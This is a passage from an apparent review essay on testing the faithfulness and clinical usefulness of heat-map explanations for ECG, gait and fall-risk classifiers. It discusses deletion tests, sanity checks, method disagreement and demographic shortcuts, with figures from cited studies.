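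The voltage at one moment of an ECG is more like a pixel than a glucose level, so this reply does very little to support heat maps drawn on raw signals. It applies much better to explanations in named terms, such as "average heart rate". But named terms only make an explanation readable. In Kuschel and colleagues' examples, they did little to distinguish the correct seizure alert from the false one.

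Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanations can complement clinical trials, though not replace them. They are responding to the view that trials should decide whether a tool is good enough and that explanations are secondary. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants may differ from the patients who later use the tool. If an explanation reveals that a model is implausible, the model can be stopped before a trial begins, and clinicians can report odd explanations they notice in daily use.

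The two false AF alerts suggest that heat maps and validation help with different errors. The heat map exposes the noisy recording, although an automatic check of signal quality might do so more simply. Validation is more useful for the alert caused by premature contractions. If a manufacturer measured accuracy separately in people who have them frequently, it could tell the doctor how often the watch is wrong about patients like hers, which a heat map cannot show.

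## Computational tests of whether explanations match the model

Validation shows how often a model is wrong, but not whether the heat map beside an alert describes what the model computed. The first of the five premises in the previous section was that it does, and researchers can test this without recruiting clinicians or wearers. Because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with, each test checks for an effect that a faithful explanation should produce, such as a fall in the model's output when the highlighted part of the input is removed, though this effect can be misleading.

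### Deleting and inserting parts of the signal

If the highest-scored parts of a signal mattered most to the model, removing them should change the output most. In a deletion test, the software removes the highest-scored part, runs the model again, removes the next part, and so on. It then starts again with the original signal and removes the lowest-scored parts first. The outputs from each order form a deletion curve.

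Suppose software cuts an ECG strip into ten segments, and the model's output for atrial fibrillation (AF) is 0.90 on the intact strip. These are invented outputs after the removal of one to five segments:

| Segments removed | Highest-scored first | Lowest-scored first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
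| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The degradation score (DS) is the average gap between the curves:

DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Hᵢ)

where m is the number of steps, Lᵢ is the output after removing the i lowest-scored segments, and Hᵢ is the output after removing the i highest-scored ones. Here it is 2.25 / 5 = 0.45. The score can run from −1 to 1. A score of zero means that the order of removal made no difference, and a negative score means that the parts with low attributions mattered more.

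An insertion test works in the opposite direction. The software starts from a blank signal and restores the highest-scored parts first, and the output should rise quickly.

Both tests measure how compact an explanation is as well as how faithful it is, a point Baer and colleagues make about such metrics in their 2026 paper. A single premature beat can carry all the evidence for an output, so removing it makes the curve fall at once. Evidence for AF runs through the whole strip, so even a perfect ranking would make the curve fall slowly. A lower degradation score for an AF detector than for a premature-beat detector therefore doesn't show that the AF detector's explanations are worse.

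### Why deletion can mislead

As in occlusion, the software has to replace the removed samples with something, such as zeros or noise, and the resulting signal may be unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may then fall because the signal is unusual rather than because the removed samples were important.

Suppose a network was trained only on clean ECGs, and its AF output drops from 0.90 to 0.40 whenever any one second of the trace is flat. A test that flattened only the highest-scored parts would count this drop as a success for any heat map, even a random one. Flattening the lowest-scored parts as well prevents that mistake, because both curves would drop to 0.40 and the degradation score would be near zero. But a perfectly faithful heat map would also score near zero, so the test could not tell good maps from bad ones.

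Even the comparison of the two curves fails if the highest-scored samples are also the tallest. Replacing the peak of a heartbeat with zero changes the trace far more than replacing a sample that is already close to zero. Ranking the samples by height alone, without using the model, could therefore still produce a respectable degradation score. This is a concern for ECGs because of the bias towards tall waves described earlier.

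The replacement value can also work better for one class than another. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods with two neural networks on four standard datasets, none of them medical. They replaced up to half of each signal in steps of 2%, using six kinds of replacement, including zeros, noise and local averages.

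On FordA, a dataset with two classes, integrated gradients had an average degradation score of 0.173 for one network when zeros replaced the removed samples. Baer and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score, which subtracts half the difference between the two classes' scores from the average. With two classes of equal size, this equals the worse class's score. It was 0.000 here, so the other class must have scored about 0.35. On the Wafer dataset, occlusion had an average of 0.329 with the other network and local averages as replacements, but an adjusted score of only 0.038.

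The researchers suspect that the networks had learned to associate certain values with certain classes. If flat stretches are typical of class 0, adding more of them to a class 0 recording will support that output no matter which samples they replace. The experiments did not isolate this mechanism, but the scores did depend on which constant the researchers inserted, which is consistent with it. Zeros might similarly push an AF detector toward an AF output and away from a normal one, because a flat stretch has no P waves.

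Averages over a whole dataset also hide individual failures, as *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) points out. An average fall of 0.40 in the output could mean a fall of 0.40 for every patient, or 0.80 for half of them and none for the rest. The paper recommends plotting the distribution of falls across recordings. This distribution is more informative than the average for a doctor looking at one alert, but it doesn't show which group her patient belongs to.

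### Retraining the model, or training it with gaps

Retraining the model on recordings that contain gaps can make the gaps less strange to it. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019 under the name ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR removes the highest-scored parts of every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the new network ROAR trains need not use the same evidence as the original. Suppose an AF detector relies entirely on missing P waves, and a faithful heat map marks the places where they should be. With those places removed, a new network can learn to recognise AF from the spacing of the beats, and accuracy hardly falls. ROAR would score the faithful map poorly because it measures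 how much information the rest of the recording contains, which is useful to know about a dataset but doesn't show what the original network used. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training a new network for each attribution method and each amount of data removed.

Turbé and colleagues trained the network only once, corrupting a random share of the signal in each training batch, and later used the same kind of corruption in the deletion test. Because the network had already seen corrupted signals, a fall in its output was more likely to mean that something important had been removed. They applied this procedure to six attribution methods, three types of network and three datasets, one of which consisted of ECGs. They summarised the results with two measures, one based on whether the highest-scored time steps matter most to the network, and the other also taking into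 account whether the lowest-scored ones matter least. They used a random ranking for comparison.

This seems the soundest form of deletion test for a developer who is about to train a model. It is less useful to a hospital that wants to check a model it already has. If the manufacturer trained that model on complete signals, signals with gaps still differ from its training data. A second version trained with gaps might rely on different evidence, because training with frequent gaps tends to favor networks that use several parts of the signal.

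### Planting a known pattern

Real signals lack a ground truth for what an explanation should highlight, so researchers can use artificial ones. They insert a known pattern into the signals, train a model to classify them, and check whether the attributions highlight the pattern.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built 70 such datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). A typical recording had 50 channels and 50 time steps of background, such as noise or a slow wave. In most datasets, they then added a constant to a known block of channels and time steps for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained four types of neural network, applied ten attribution methods, and reported results for networks that classified more than 95% of the signals correctly.

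The study measured precision (the share of highlighted values that belonged to the planted block) and recall (the share of the block that the method highlighted). The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right channels. When one channel scored highly at a given time step, almost all the others did too, whatever they contained. In many cases, the methods did little better than a random ranking, and the type of network affected the results more than the choice of method.

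Such a heat map for a seizure wristband would mark the seconds in which the patient was shaking but could not show whether the detector had used movement, heart rate or skin temperature. The problem largely disappeared when the data had only one channel, or when the researchers fed the whole recording as an image to a network designed for images. They take this as a sign that the methods mix up the two dimensions of the data, but could not say exactly how.

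The remedy scores time steps and channels separately. The software first blanks out each time step and measures how much the whole map changes. For the important time steps, it then blanks out each channel in turn and multiplies the channel's result by the time step's. The table gives a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, for one type of network.

| Method | Block in a fixed place | Block that moves |
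|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with the two-step correction | 0.399 | 0.335 |

The correction helps, but the maps remain far from accurate. The correction would also be slow on real signals. For a ten-second ECG with twelve leads and 5,000 time points per lead, the software might have to compute up to 65,000 maps to produce one corrected map.

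The benchmark also provided early evidence that deletion tests can mislead. Methods whose highlighted values caused the largest drop in accuracy when removed mostly had the lowest precision and recall. Unrealistic inputs probably don't explain this result, because the researchers replaced the removed values with new ones from the same background process.

Turbé and colleagues criticise the design because a network can detect a constant shift without learning anything about the order of events, which usually matters in real signals. They also object that the benchmark assumes the network uses all of the planted pattern and nothing outside it. They therefore built an artificial dataset in which the network has to combine at least two channels and learn how they vary over time.

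The main weakness of all tests that use planted patterns is their assumption about what the network uses. If two classes differ only in how long a raised stretch lasts, a network can classify perfectly from where the stretch begins and ends. A faithful map would then mark only the two edges and get a low score for missing the middle. Explanations of two networks that use different parts of the same pattern would also be scored against the same answer key, although the correct explanations differ.

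*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) later tested how well evaluation by planted patterns agrees with evaluation by deletion. Each signal had one channel and 150 time points, with a single pattern hidden in noise. The pattern was a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising line. Both classes contained the same kind of pattern, but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long, which gave eight datasets. The researchers computed attributions for two networks with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, then evaluated each attribution against the planted pattern's location and by deletion.

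The attributions were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when judged by location, but better for class 0 in six of the eight when judged by deletion. The conflict could be large. For example, with the wave of varying strength, occlusion on one of the networks had a location score of 0.681 for the strong wave and 0.308 for the weak one, but its degradation scores were 0.231 for the strong wave and 0.561 for the weak one when zeros replaced the removed samples. The two tests used alone would therefore have led to opposite conclusions.

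Across individual signals, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the dataset and class. A strong or long pattern may leave plenty of evidence after the first deletions, so the output falls slowly even if the attribution map is right. The networks may also have used only part of the pattern. Baer and colleagues suspect this for the raised level, where the attributions seemed to concentrate on the points of change. Two reasonable measures of faithfulness hardly agreed even on these signals, which were much simpler than an ECG, so a deletion score alone is weak evidence that a new method is "more faithful".

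### Randomising the model

A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If an explanation describes what the network has learned, it should change when those weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by comparing heat maps computed before and after the replacement. They randomized all layers at once, one layer after another until the whole network was random, and single layers while the rest stayed intact.

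For a model with two inputs and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). If training sets the weights to 3 and 0.1, the map highlights the first input. If random replacement then changes them to 0.2 and 1.5, the map highlights the second input instead, as it should when the model changes.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second version, in which they shuffle the training labels and train a new network on them. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the content, the network can only memorise them, and its heat maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They compared the maps using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity.

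*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the network's weights or training data, even though they did well on other measures. These results come from images, but developers have also applied Guided Grad-CAM, the sharpened map described earlier, to ECGs. An ECG map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network shows the structure of the heartbeat rather than anything the network learned about arrhythmias.

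Failing the test is a serious problem, but passing it is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because a method can react to every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong part of the signal. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that each contained two objects, with networks that had learned to classify one of the two. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. It highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for a random network looked clearly different. When an image has a single object in the middle, even a random network's map may follow the object's outline because there is nothing else to highlight.

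An ECG is more like the image with one object, because tall spikes dominate the trace. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input tend to score those spikes highly whatever the weights are, so the maps of a trained and a random network may correlate for that reason alone. Developers who run this test on ECGs should at least compare the correlation with the one the signal's height alone would produce.

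### When methods disagree about the same ECG

Comparing several explanation methods on the same output is the easiest test, since it needs no known correct explanation and no altered signals. In *Unlocking the black box* (2026), a German group compared Grad-CAM, plain gradients and a variant of SmoothGrad on a network trained to detect cardiac ischaemia, a lack of blood supply to the heart muscle, in emergency patients with chest pain. The network was trained on 29,001 ECGs, including 1,746 with ischaemia, and reached an AUROC of 0.83. All three methods highlighted regions that the group considered clinically relevant, but the regions differed between methods.

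The group did not measure how much the regions overlapped, so the size of the disagreement is unknown. Some disagreement is harmless, since the methods define a contribution differently. But clinicians should worry that three different maps of one output all seemed clinically sensible, because an emergency physician who saw only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

Turbé and colleagues show four explanation maps of one ECG for the same transformer network, and the maps differ markedly. Three of the four methods approximate Shapley values, so they should estimate much the same quantity. At least part of the difference must therefore come from approximation errors or from different choices of what counts as an absent input, rather than from different definitions.

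*Beyond Local Inspection*, the comparison with clinical guidelines described earlier, has the clearest figures on disagreement. The researchers trained four networks on a public ECG collection, one for each of four conditions, and aggregated the explanations of correctly detected cases over many heartbeats. Guidelines point to the ST segment, a low stretch between the spike and the T wave, for ischaemia, and to the spike for right bundle branch block, a conduction disorder that widens it. The table gives the share of positive attribution that fell in the part named by the guideline, and the correlation between attribution and signal height, averaged across the four conditions.

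| Method | Correlation with height | Ischaemia: share in the ST segment | Right bundle branch block: share in the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, a common version of LRP | 0.67 | 4.6% | 97.0% |
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 0.16 | 63.8% | 87.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 29.0% | 96.2% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 14.7% | 91.1% |
| Gradient | 0.07 | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 38.1% | 31.9% |

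SIGN changes the formula slightly by multiplying by the signal's sign (plus or minus) instead of its height, so tall waves don't automatically get more attribution. With this change, the share of attribution in the ST segment rose from 4.6% to 63.8%. The network and recordings were the same, so the network cannot be the reason for the difference.

LRP-ε looks excellent when tested only on bundle branch block, where the relevant part of the signal is also the tallest. For 12 of the 13 methods in the study, agreement was worst for ischaemia. A developer who checks heat maps on a few examples of one condition could therefore choose a method that fails on another.

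None of this proves that the SIGN version is faithful, as the researchers acknowledge, because the ischaemia network might really have used the spike or the T wave. Agreement among all 13 methods would not have proved it either, because they could share the same bias. The study covers only one type of network and does not include rhythm disorders such as AF.

Agreement with experts is an even weaker guide when there are few cases and many settings to choose from. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) compared attributions with the segments that two experts had marked on 20 ECGs. The network classified recordings only as normal or abnormal. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared length divided by the sum of the two marked lengths. The best attributions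 on the ordinary ECG scored 0.47. Attributions transferred from the ECG network to CineECG, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the electrical impulse's path through the heart, scored 0.56.

The attribution method, the processing and the cut-off for "highlighted" were chosen to maximise the score on the same 20 cases, so the score would probably be lower on new cases. A map can also get a Dice score near 0.5 without singling out any part of the trace. If experts mark 30% of a trace, a map that highlights all of it scores 0.46.

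On the reconstruction, overlap with the experts was higher when the network's diagnosis differed from theirs (0.57) than when it agreed (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that the network had located the abnormality but misclassified it in its last step. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a doctor could not use a sensible-looking map as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

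Explanations from a single method can also vary with how it is applied. *Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis* (2026) used Grad-CAM on a network that distinguishes five fast heart rhythms, and warns that the maps may depend on the network's design and on the layer the developer selects. The maps were still somewhat useful for finding faults. In several false alerts for atrial flutter, a rhythm disorder related to AF, they suggested that the network had mistaken noise for extra P waves. The researchers based this interpretation on looking at selected examples and did not report testing it, for instance by removing the noise and rerunning the network.

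### Cues that nobody suspects

The best argument for giving heat maps to developers is that the maps can help them find faults of this kind. Networks often learn spurious cues, features that happen to go with the diagnosis in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. A developer who already suspects a cue can look for it directly, but a cue that nobody has thought of is harder to find.

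In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that case with images. They planted artificial cues in the training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then examined three kinds of explanation: attributions, concept activation, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an output. None was effective at detecting this reliance when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also gave false alarms, indicating that a model relied on the cue when it did not.

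False alarms matter as much as misses. When the maps produce both, a developer cannot clear a model because its maps look clean or reject it because they look suspicious.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and offers a way to compare all types of explainer on this task. Research of this kind compares explanations from models that rely on a cue with explanations from models that don't. A measurable difference shows that the explanations contain some information about the cue. In practice, however, a developer has only one model and has to notice the problem without a clean version to compare it with.

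These studies include no comparable experiment on body signals, but the blurred background has a close counterpart in an ECG. Suppose the machines in one intensive care unit add a faint hum from the power supply to every trace, and the unit's patients are much sicker than average. A network could learn to predict severe illness from the hum. Because the hum runs through the whole recording, a heat map over time couldn't single it out and might well highlight the heartbeats instead. A map over frequencies could show a peak at 50 or 60 Hz, but only if the developer thought to compute one. Once she suspects the hum, she can filter it out, rerun the network and see whether the predictions change.

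## Comparisons with biomechanics in gait, fall-risk and activity studies

Biomechanics describes how a stiff knee or a painful hip changes the way a person walks. Researchers who study movement can therefore check whether an explanation highlights the joint and the moment where the change should appear, a comparison that the computational tests lack.

In most of these studies, researchers record patients and healthy people walking, train a classifier to tell the groups apart, compute attributions and average them over each group. They then compare the highest-scoring joints or phases of the step with the biomechanics literature or a gait expert's opinion. This comparison tests whether the attributions are plausible, but many researchers also treat agreement as a sign that the model itself is sound.

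### Force plates, heat maps and one expert

During the stance phase, when a foot is on the ground, a force plate in the floor can record how hard the ground pushes back, vertically and in two horizontal directions. In a healthy step, the vertical force peaks as the leg takes the body's weight, dips, and peaks again as the foot pushes off.

*On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis* (Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues, 2019) used such recordings from 132 patients with hip, knee or ankle disorders and 62 healthy people. Each person walked over the plates five times at their own pace, and each recording gave 606 values, 101 per direction for each leg. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that draws a flat boundary between groups), a fully connected neural network and a convolutional network, and explained all three with LRP.

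One check on the heat maps used statistical parametric mapping, which tests at every point of a curve whether two groups differ. For the other, an expert with more than ten years' experience in gait analysis judged whether the highlighted regions made clinical sense.

Both checks gave good results after the researchers rescaled the forces to a common range. In the comparison of patients with healthy people, the correlation between relevance and the size of the group difference was 0.73. The expert noted that the highest relevance scores mostly fell when the leg takes the body's weight and when it pushes off, the phases most sensitive to gait problems. The expert linked the scores to limited knee bending in knee patients and to cautious loading of the painful side in hip patients.

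Without rescaling, the correlation was 0.61, and nearly all the relevance was assigned to the vertical force, which has by far the widest range. Rescaling hardly affected accuracy. When the researchers set the horizontal forces to zero and retrained the classifiers, accuracy changed by between −5.0 and +1.2 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. The horizontal forces that looked relevant after rescaling were therefore largely redundant, at least for a retrained classifier.

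Slijepcevic and colleagues recommend rescaling partly because the maps produced without it were not clinically reasonable. This may be good advice, but if developers choose the preprocessing that gives the most sensible maps, those maps are no longer independent evidence that the model is right.

The classifiers also appeared to use different parts of the step. The vertical force at the very start and end of the stance phase scored highly for the support vector machine and the fully connected network, but not for the convolutional network. Slijepcevic and colleagues suggest that unsteady balance and measurement noise at those moments contribute to this. The explanation method may also contribute. Rescaling the inputs to a range from −1 to 1 turns a vertical force of zero, which occurs at the start and end of every step, into −1, one of the two most extreme values. For a linear classifier,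 LRP multiplies each input by its weight, so an extreme input can produce a large score. For the convolutional network's first layer, the researchers used a different LRP rule that ignores the size of the input. The maps could therefore differ at these points even if the classifiers had learned much the same thing.

### Changing the input or the classifier

An explanation may also change when the developer represents the same movement differently. Dindorf, Teufl and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of Input Representations for Gait Classification in Patients*, recorded 27 healthy people and 20 patients who had had a hip replacement about two weeks earlier. Everyone wore seven motion sensors during a six-minute walk, and software converted the signals into joint angles. The researchers represented 20 strides per person in three forms, picked the best of several standard classifiers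 for each form, and explained that classifier's decisions with LIME.

| Input | Values per stride | Best accuracy | Movements that LIME ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole angle curves | 2,100 | 95.88% | Ankle rotation; bending of the knee and hip |
| Minimum, maximum, range and differences between sides | 74 | 97.38% | Bending of the hip and knee; pelvic tilt; ankle rotation |
| Automatically extracted features | 8,349 | 100% | Bending of the knee and ankle; rotation of the hip, knee and pelvis |

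The most accurate input was also the hardest to interpret. Its top features included a yes-or-no value for whether the standard deviation of the knee angle exceeds a set multiple of the angle's range, which means little to a physiotherapist. Dindorf and colleagues therefore recommend the other two inputs for clinical use.

Several of the highlighted movements match earlier findings of a smaller range of hip and knee movement and altered ankle rotation after this operation. But the researchers note that motion sensors measure rotation less accurately than bending. The ankle finding could therefore be partly measurement error, even though it agrees with earlier research.

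The model also classified one patient's stride as healthy. LIME attributed this output mainly to movements that resembled those of healthy people, such as knee bending. The explanation is consistent with either a good recovery or an outlier stride that the model could not handle.

In *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) found that a highly accurate model can still give unstable explanations. They used force plates and cameras that tracked markers on the body to record 57 healthy young adults, who each walked 20 times in one session. The models had to recognise which person was walking. Most identified more than 95% of the recordings correctly from forces alone, and several made no errors when they used joint angles.

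LRP highlighted features that distinguished each person, such as the vertical force late in the step for one participant and how far the ankle bent while the foot was in the air for another. For the same person, it mostly highlighted similar features across models. However, two linear models differed greatly in how much their LRP scores varied between recordings of the same person, even though both identified everyone correctly from full-body joint angles. The coefficient of variation (spread relative to the size of the scores) was 4.27 for one and 0.56 for the other. A therapist could learn very little about a patient from a single heat map of the more variable model.

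The data don't yet support the suggestion by Horst and colleagues that therapists could use such signatures to tailor treatment, for example by strengthening the muscles that extend the ankle. All the participants were healthy, and a feature that distinguishes one person from 56 others isn't necessarily a problem. Some of these features may also come from how the markers were placed. If an assessor had put a participant's knee markers slightly out of position, for instance, all 20 recordings of that person could share the same distortion.

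### Why a sensible heat map proves little

If a classifier separates knee patients from healthy people, a faithful explanation has to describe what the classifier uses to tell them apart, which may differ from a biomechanical description of how the patients walk.

| What the classifier uses | Heat map | What a gait expert sees |
|---|---|---|
| Limited knee bending | Faithful | Sensible regions |
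| Limited knee bending | Unfaithful | Possibly odd regions |
| Noise at the edge of the recording | Faithful | An odd region |
| Noise at the edge of the recording | Unfaithful, biased towards large forces | Sensible regions |
| Slow walking | Faithful | Sensible regions |

A developer who discards explanation methods because their maps look odd to the expert may discard the faithful map that exposes the noise and keep the unfaithful one that hides it. The bias in the fourth row is realistic, because a common version of LRP was biased towards tall waves in the ECG comparison described earlier, and Slijepcevic and colleagues used that version for most layers of their models.

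Statistical parametric mapping does not solve this problem, because it uses only the data and would give the same result for any classifier. A heat map can also easily agree with its results by chance when two groups differ almost everywhere, as they did for most movements in the hip-replacement study. If 70% of a curve differs significantly between groups, a random heat map will put about 70% of its weight on significant regions.

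Researchers sometimes ask participants to imitate specific impairments so that the expected answer is known in advance. In *Classifying simulated gait impairments using privacy-preserving explainable artificial intelligence*, Reddy, Anand and colleagues (2025) used mobile phones to film 27 able-bodied physiotherapy students and teachers. They walked normally and imitated six impaired gaits, including a Parkinsonian gait and a limp caused by pain. Software located 33 points on the body in each frame, and the best classifier recognised the gait in 86.5% of cases when it used front and side views together.

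To find out which points mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of each feature and measured how far performance fell. Points on the legs mattered most, which they describe as "aligning with clinical understanding". But the participants were acting out clinicians' descriptions of these gaits, so this agreement was likely from the start. The agreement is also a weak test because almost any working gait classifier would depend on the legs.

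One clear advantage of the design is that the same people performed all seven gaits, so the classifier could not separate the classes by age or body weight. It could still have used speed and step length, since participants took an average of 10.4 strides per video when imitating Parkinson's disease and 4.6 when walking normally.

### Walking speed as a hidden cue

Patients with gait disorders usually walk more slowly than healthy people, and speed alone changes the forces between the foot and the ground. At a brisk pace, the body rises and falls more with each step, so the vertical force has high peaks with a deep dip between them. At a slow pace, the vertical force stays closer to body weight and the horizontal forces shrink. A healthy person walking slowly can therefore produce a force curve much like a patient's.

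Suppose a classifier has learned only to recognise flattened curves. A faithful heat map would mark the two peaks and the dip, because the flattening appears there. An expert would see weight-bearing and push-off highlighted, and would probably think of pain or weak muscles. Researchers often stretch every step to the same duration before training, as Slijepcevic and Dindorf did. This removes the step's duration from the data but leaves the flattening.

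The expert in the force-plate study said that these phases change in patients because of slower walking, as well as pain, stiffness and weakness. The heat maps can't show which of these reasons caused a change. Slijepcevic and colleagues also say that speed and body mass may have affected the signals.

Their published group averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the classifiers' accuracy walking speed could explain. Healthy participants walked at an average of 4.1 (standard deviation 0.3) and ankle patients at 3.4 (standard deviation 0.4). (The paper gives the unit as metres per second, but 4.1 metres per second is a running speed, so the unit is probably kilometres per hour.) If speeds follow a bell curve, a speed cut-off of 3.8 would classify about 84% of each group correctly without any force-plate data. The corresponding figures are about 80% for knee patients and 75% for hip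 patients. The researchers interpreted heat maps only for tasks on which accuracy averaged above 80%, so speed could account for much of the classifiers' success. Sex is another possible cue, since 79% of the patients were men, compared with 45% of the healthy group.

Age is an even bigger concern in the hip-replacement study. The healthy participants averaged 24.6 years old and the patients 57.8, with so little spread within each group that a cut-off at 34 years would separate them almost perfectly. Dindorf and colleagues acknowledge that age and weight may have influenced the classification and call for repeating the study with matched groups.

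*Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy* tested such suspicions directly. The audit used a public gait dataset with four diagnostic classes, including Parkinson's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and compared models given different information. The AUROC values below are averages over the four classes.

| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gait features | 0.832 |
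| Five anthropometric variables, with no gait features | 0.812 |
| Gait features after subtracting what the confounders predict | 0.755 |
| Age and walking speed only | 0.743 |

The gait model's advantage over the two simple models was not statistically reliable. For Parkinson's disease, age alone did better than all 37 gait features combined. The estimates are unstable, because performance was still changing as the researchers added training data.

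SHAP helped to show how the gait model worked. For ALS, the class whose results worsened most after the correction, 60.2% of the attribution went to speed-dependent features that measure absolute durations, such as how long a phase of the stride lasts. The attribution was informative because the feature names distinguished duration from other properties. Even so, a neurologist who saw it without the comparison models might have found it reassuring, since she would expect a patient with ALS to have long stride times.

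If a disease makes people walk slowly, subtracting the effect of speed removes part of the disease's real effect along with the confounding, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the original model was useless. Whether speed is a legitimate cue depends on the question. Walking speed may be a good sign that someone is unwell, but it can be measured with a stopwatch and can't show whether the problem is in the knee or the ankle.

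Matching patients and controls for age and sex does not remove the difference in walking speed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Sensor-Based Gait Analysis* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2022) studied only women over 65, who walked at their preferred speed with motion sensors in their insoles. A classifier separated ten women with sarcopenia, a loss of muscle mass and strength, from ten without it with 93.75% accuracy. People with sarcopenia tend to walk slowly, according to the paper. A developer could test whether the classifier relies on speed by asking healthy people to walk at the patients' pace and checking whether it labels them as patients.

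In activity recognition, by contrast, the pace of movement is part of what the model should detect. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Auxetic cTPU Knee-Worn Sensors*, Elkhouly, Asghar and Raj (2026) recorded one person running, walking, standing and sitting with a stretch sensor on a knee brace. A random forest classified all 75 movement cycles correctly. In the SHAP analysis, frequency features mainly identified running and walking, while the average signal distinguished standing from sitting. This makes sense because the knee bends more often per second in running and stays bent in sitting. The study had only one participant, so it can't show whether the same features would work for anyone else.

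### What two reviews found

These weaknesses are common in the field. *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis* (Xiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies published up to October 2024. *Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment* (Samdani, Khan and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 studies with 5,484 participants, although two of those studies used clinical assessments instead of wearable sensors. The table shows the most common types of explanation; some gait studies used more than one.

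| Type of explanation | Gait studies (of 31) | Fall-risk studies (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 11 | 3 |
| LRP | 7 | 0 |
| LIME, including variants | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 0 |
| Decision-tree rules | Largely outside the review's scope | 3 |
| Coefficients of a regression model | Largely outside the review's scope | 2 |

Fall-risk researchers relied more on interpretable models, apparently with little loss of accuracy. On comparable tasks, Samdani and colleagues report accuracies of 65% to 84% for interpretable models and 67% to 77% for more complex ones. These ranges come from different datasets, so they don't show that either type is better.

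None of the 11 fall-risk studies tested its model on data from another site or period, and the reviewers rated all of them at high risk of bias in their analysis. In the gait review, 10 of the 31 studies had fewer than 50 participants. Only one of the 31 reported how faithfully its explanations matched the model.

Walking speed was among the most consistent predictors of fall risk, appearing in at least four of the 11 studies. Samdani and colleagues see the models' agreement with clinical knowledge as further evidence for the established risk factors. But part of the agreement may come from how researchers define risk. Some measured it with the Timed Up and Go test, in which a person stands up, walks a short distance and returns. If a slow result counts as high risk, an explanation that points to slow walking partly repeats the definition.

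Only two of the fall-risk studies explained both individual outputs and the model's general behaviour. Clinicians need the individual explanations, but even these may not tell them what to do. Samdani and colleagues give the example of a person with an artificial leg who walks slowly because the socket fits badly. The model may correctly associate slow walking with a higher risk of falling, but the remedy is to adjust the socket rather than train the muscles. The example is hypothetical, since no study in their review included people with artificial legs.

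Neither review extracted data on whether anyone had tested each study's explanations with clinicians or patients. Xiang and colleagues call for such tests, and Samdani and colleagues conclude from the Xiang review that the clinical usefulness of gait explanations is still largely undemonstrated.

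## Experiments on predicting a model from its explanations

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output from its explanation. It is one of the easiest ways to test whether people learn anything from an explanation, because researchers can run it online in minutes, without patients. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes it from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, its output and the explanation, and then predict the model's output when the input changes.

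Only a few such experiments use signals, and they differ so much in what participants see that their scores need careful reading.

### Heat maps with a known amount of error

Baer and colleagues (2026) tested whether people predict a classifier's decisions better when its heat maps are more faithful. They simulated both the classifier and the signals so that they could set the faithfulness exactly. Each signal was a randomly wandering line of 200 points with a peak or a valley added somewhere along 30 of them. An added peak meant class A and an added valley meant class B. The line also had natural peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily find the added one by eye.

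The heat map marked its location. To make a map less correct, the researchers shifted the highlighted stretch sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region, without changing the colours, noise or smoothness. Even with a fully correct map, participants still had to look at the curve under the colour and work out that its direction mattered.

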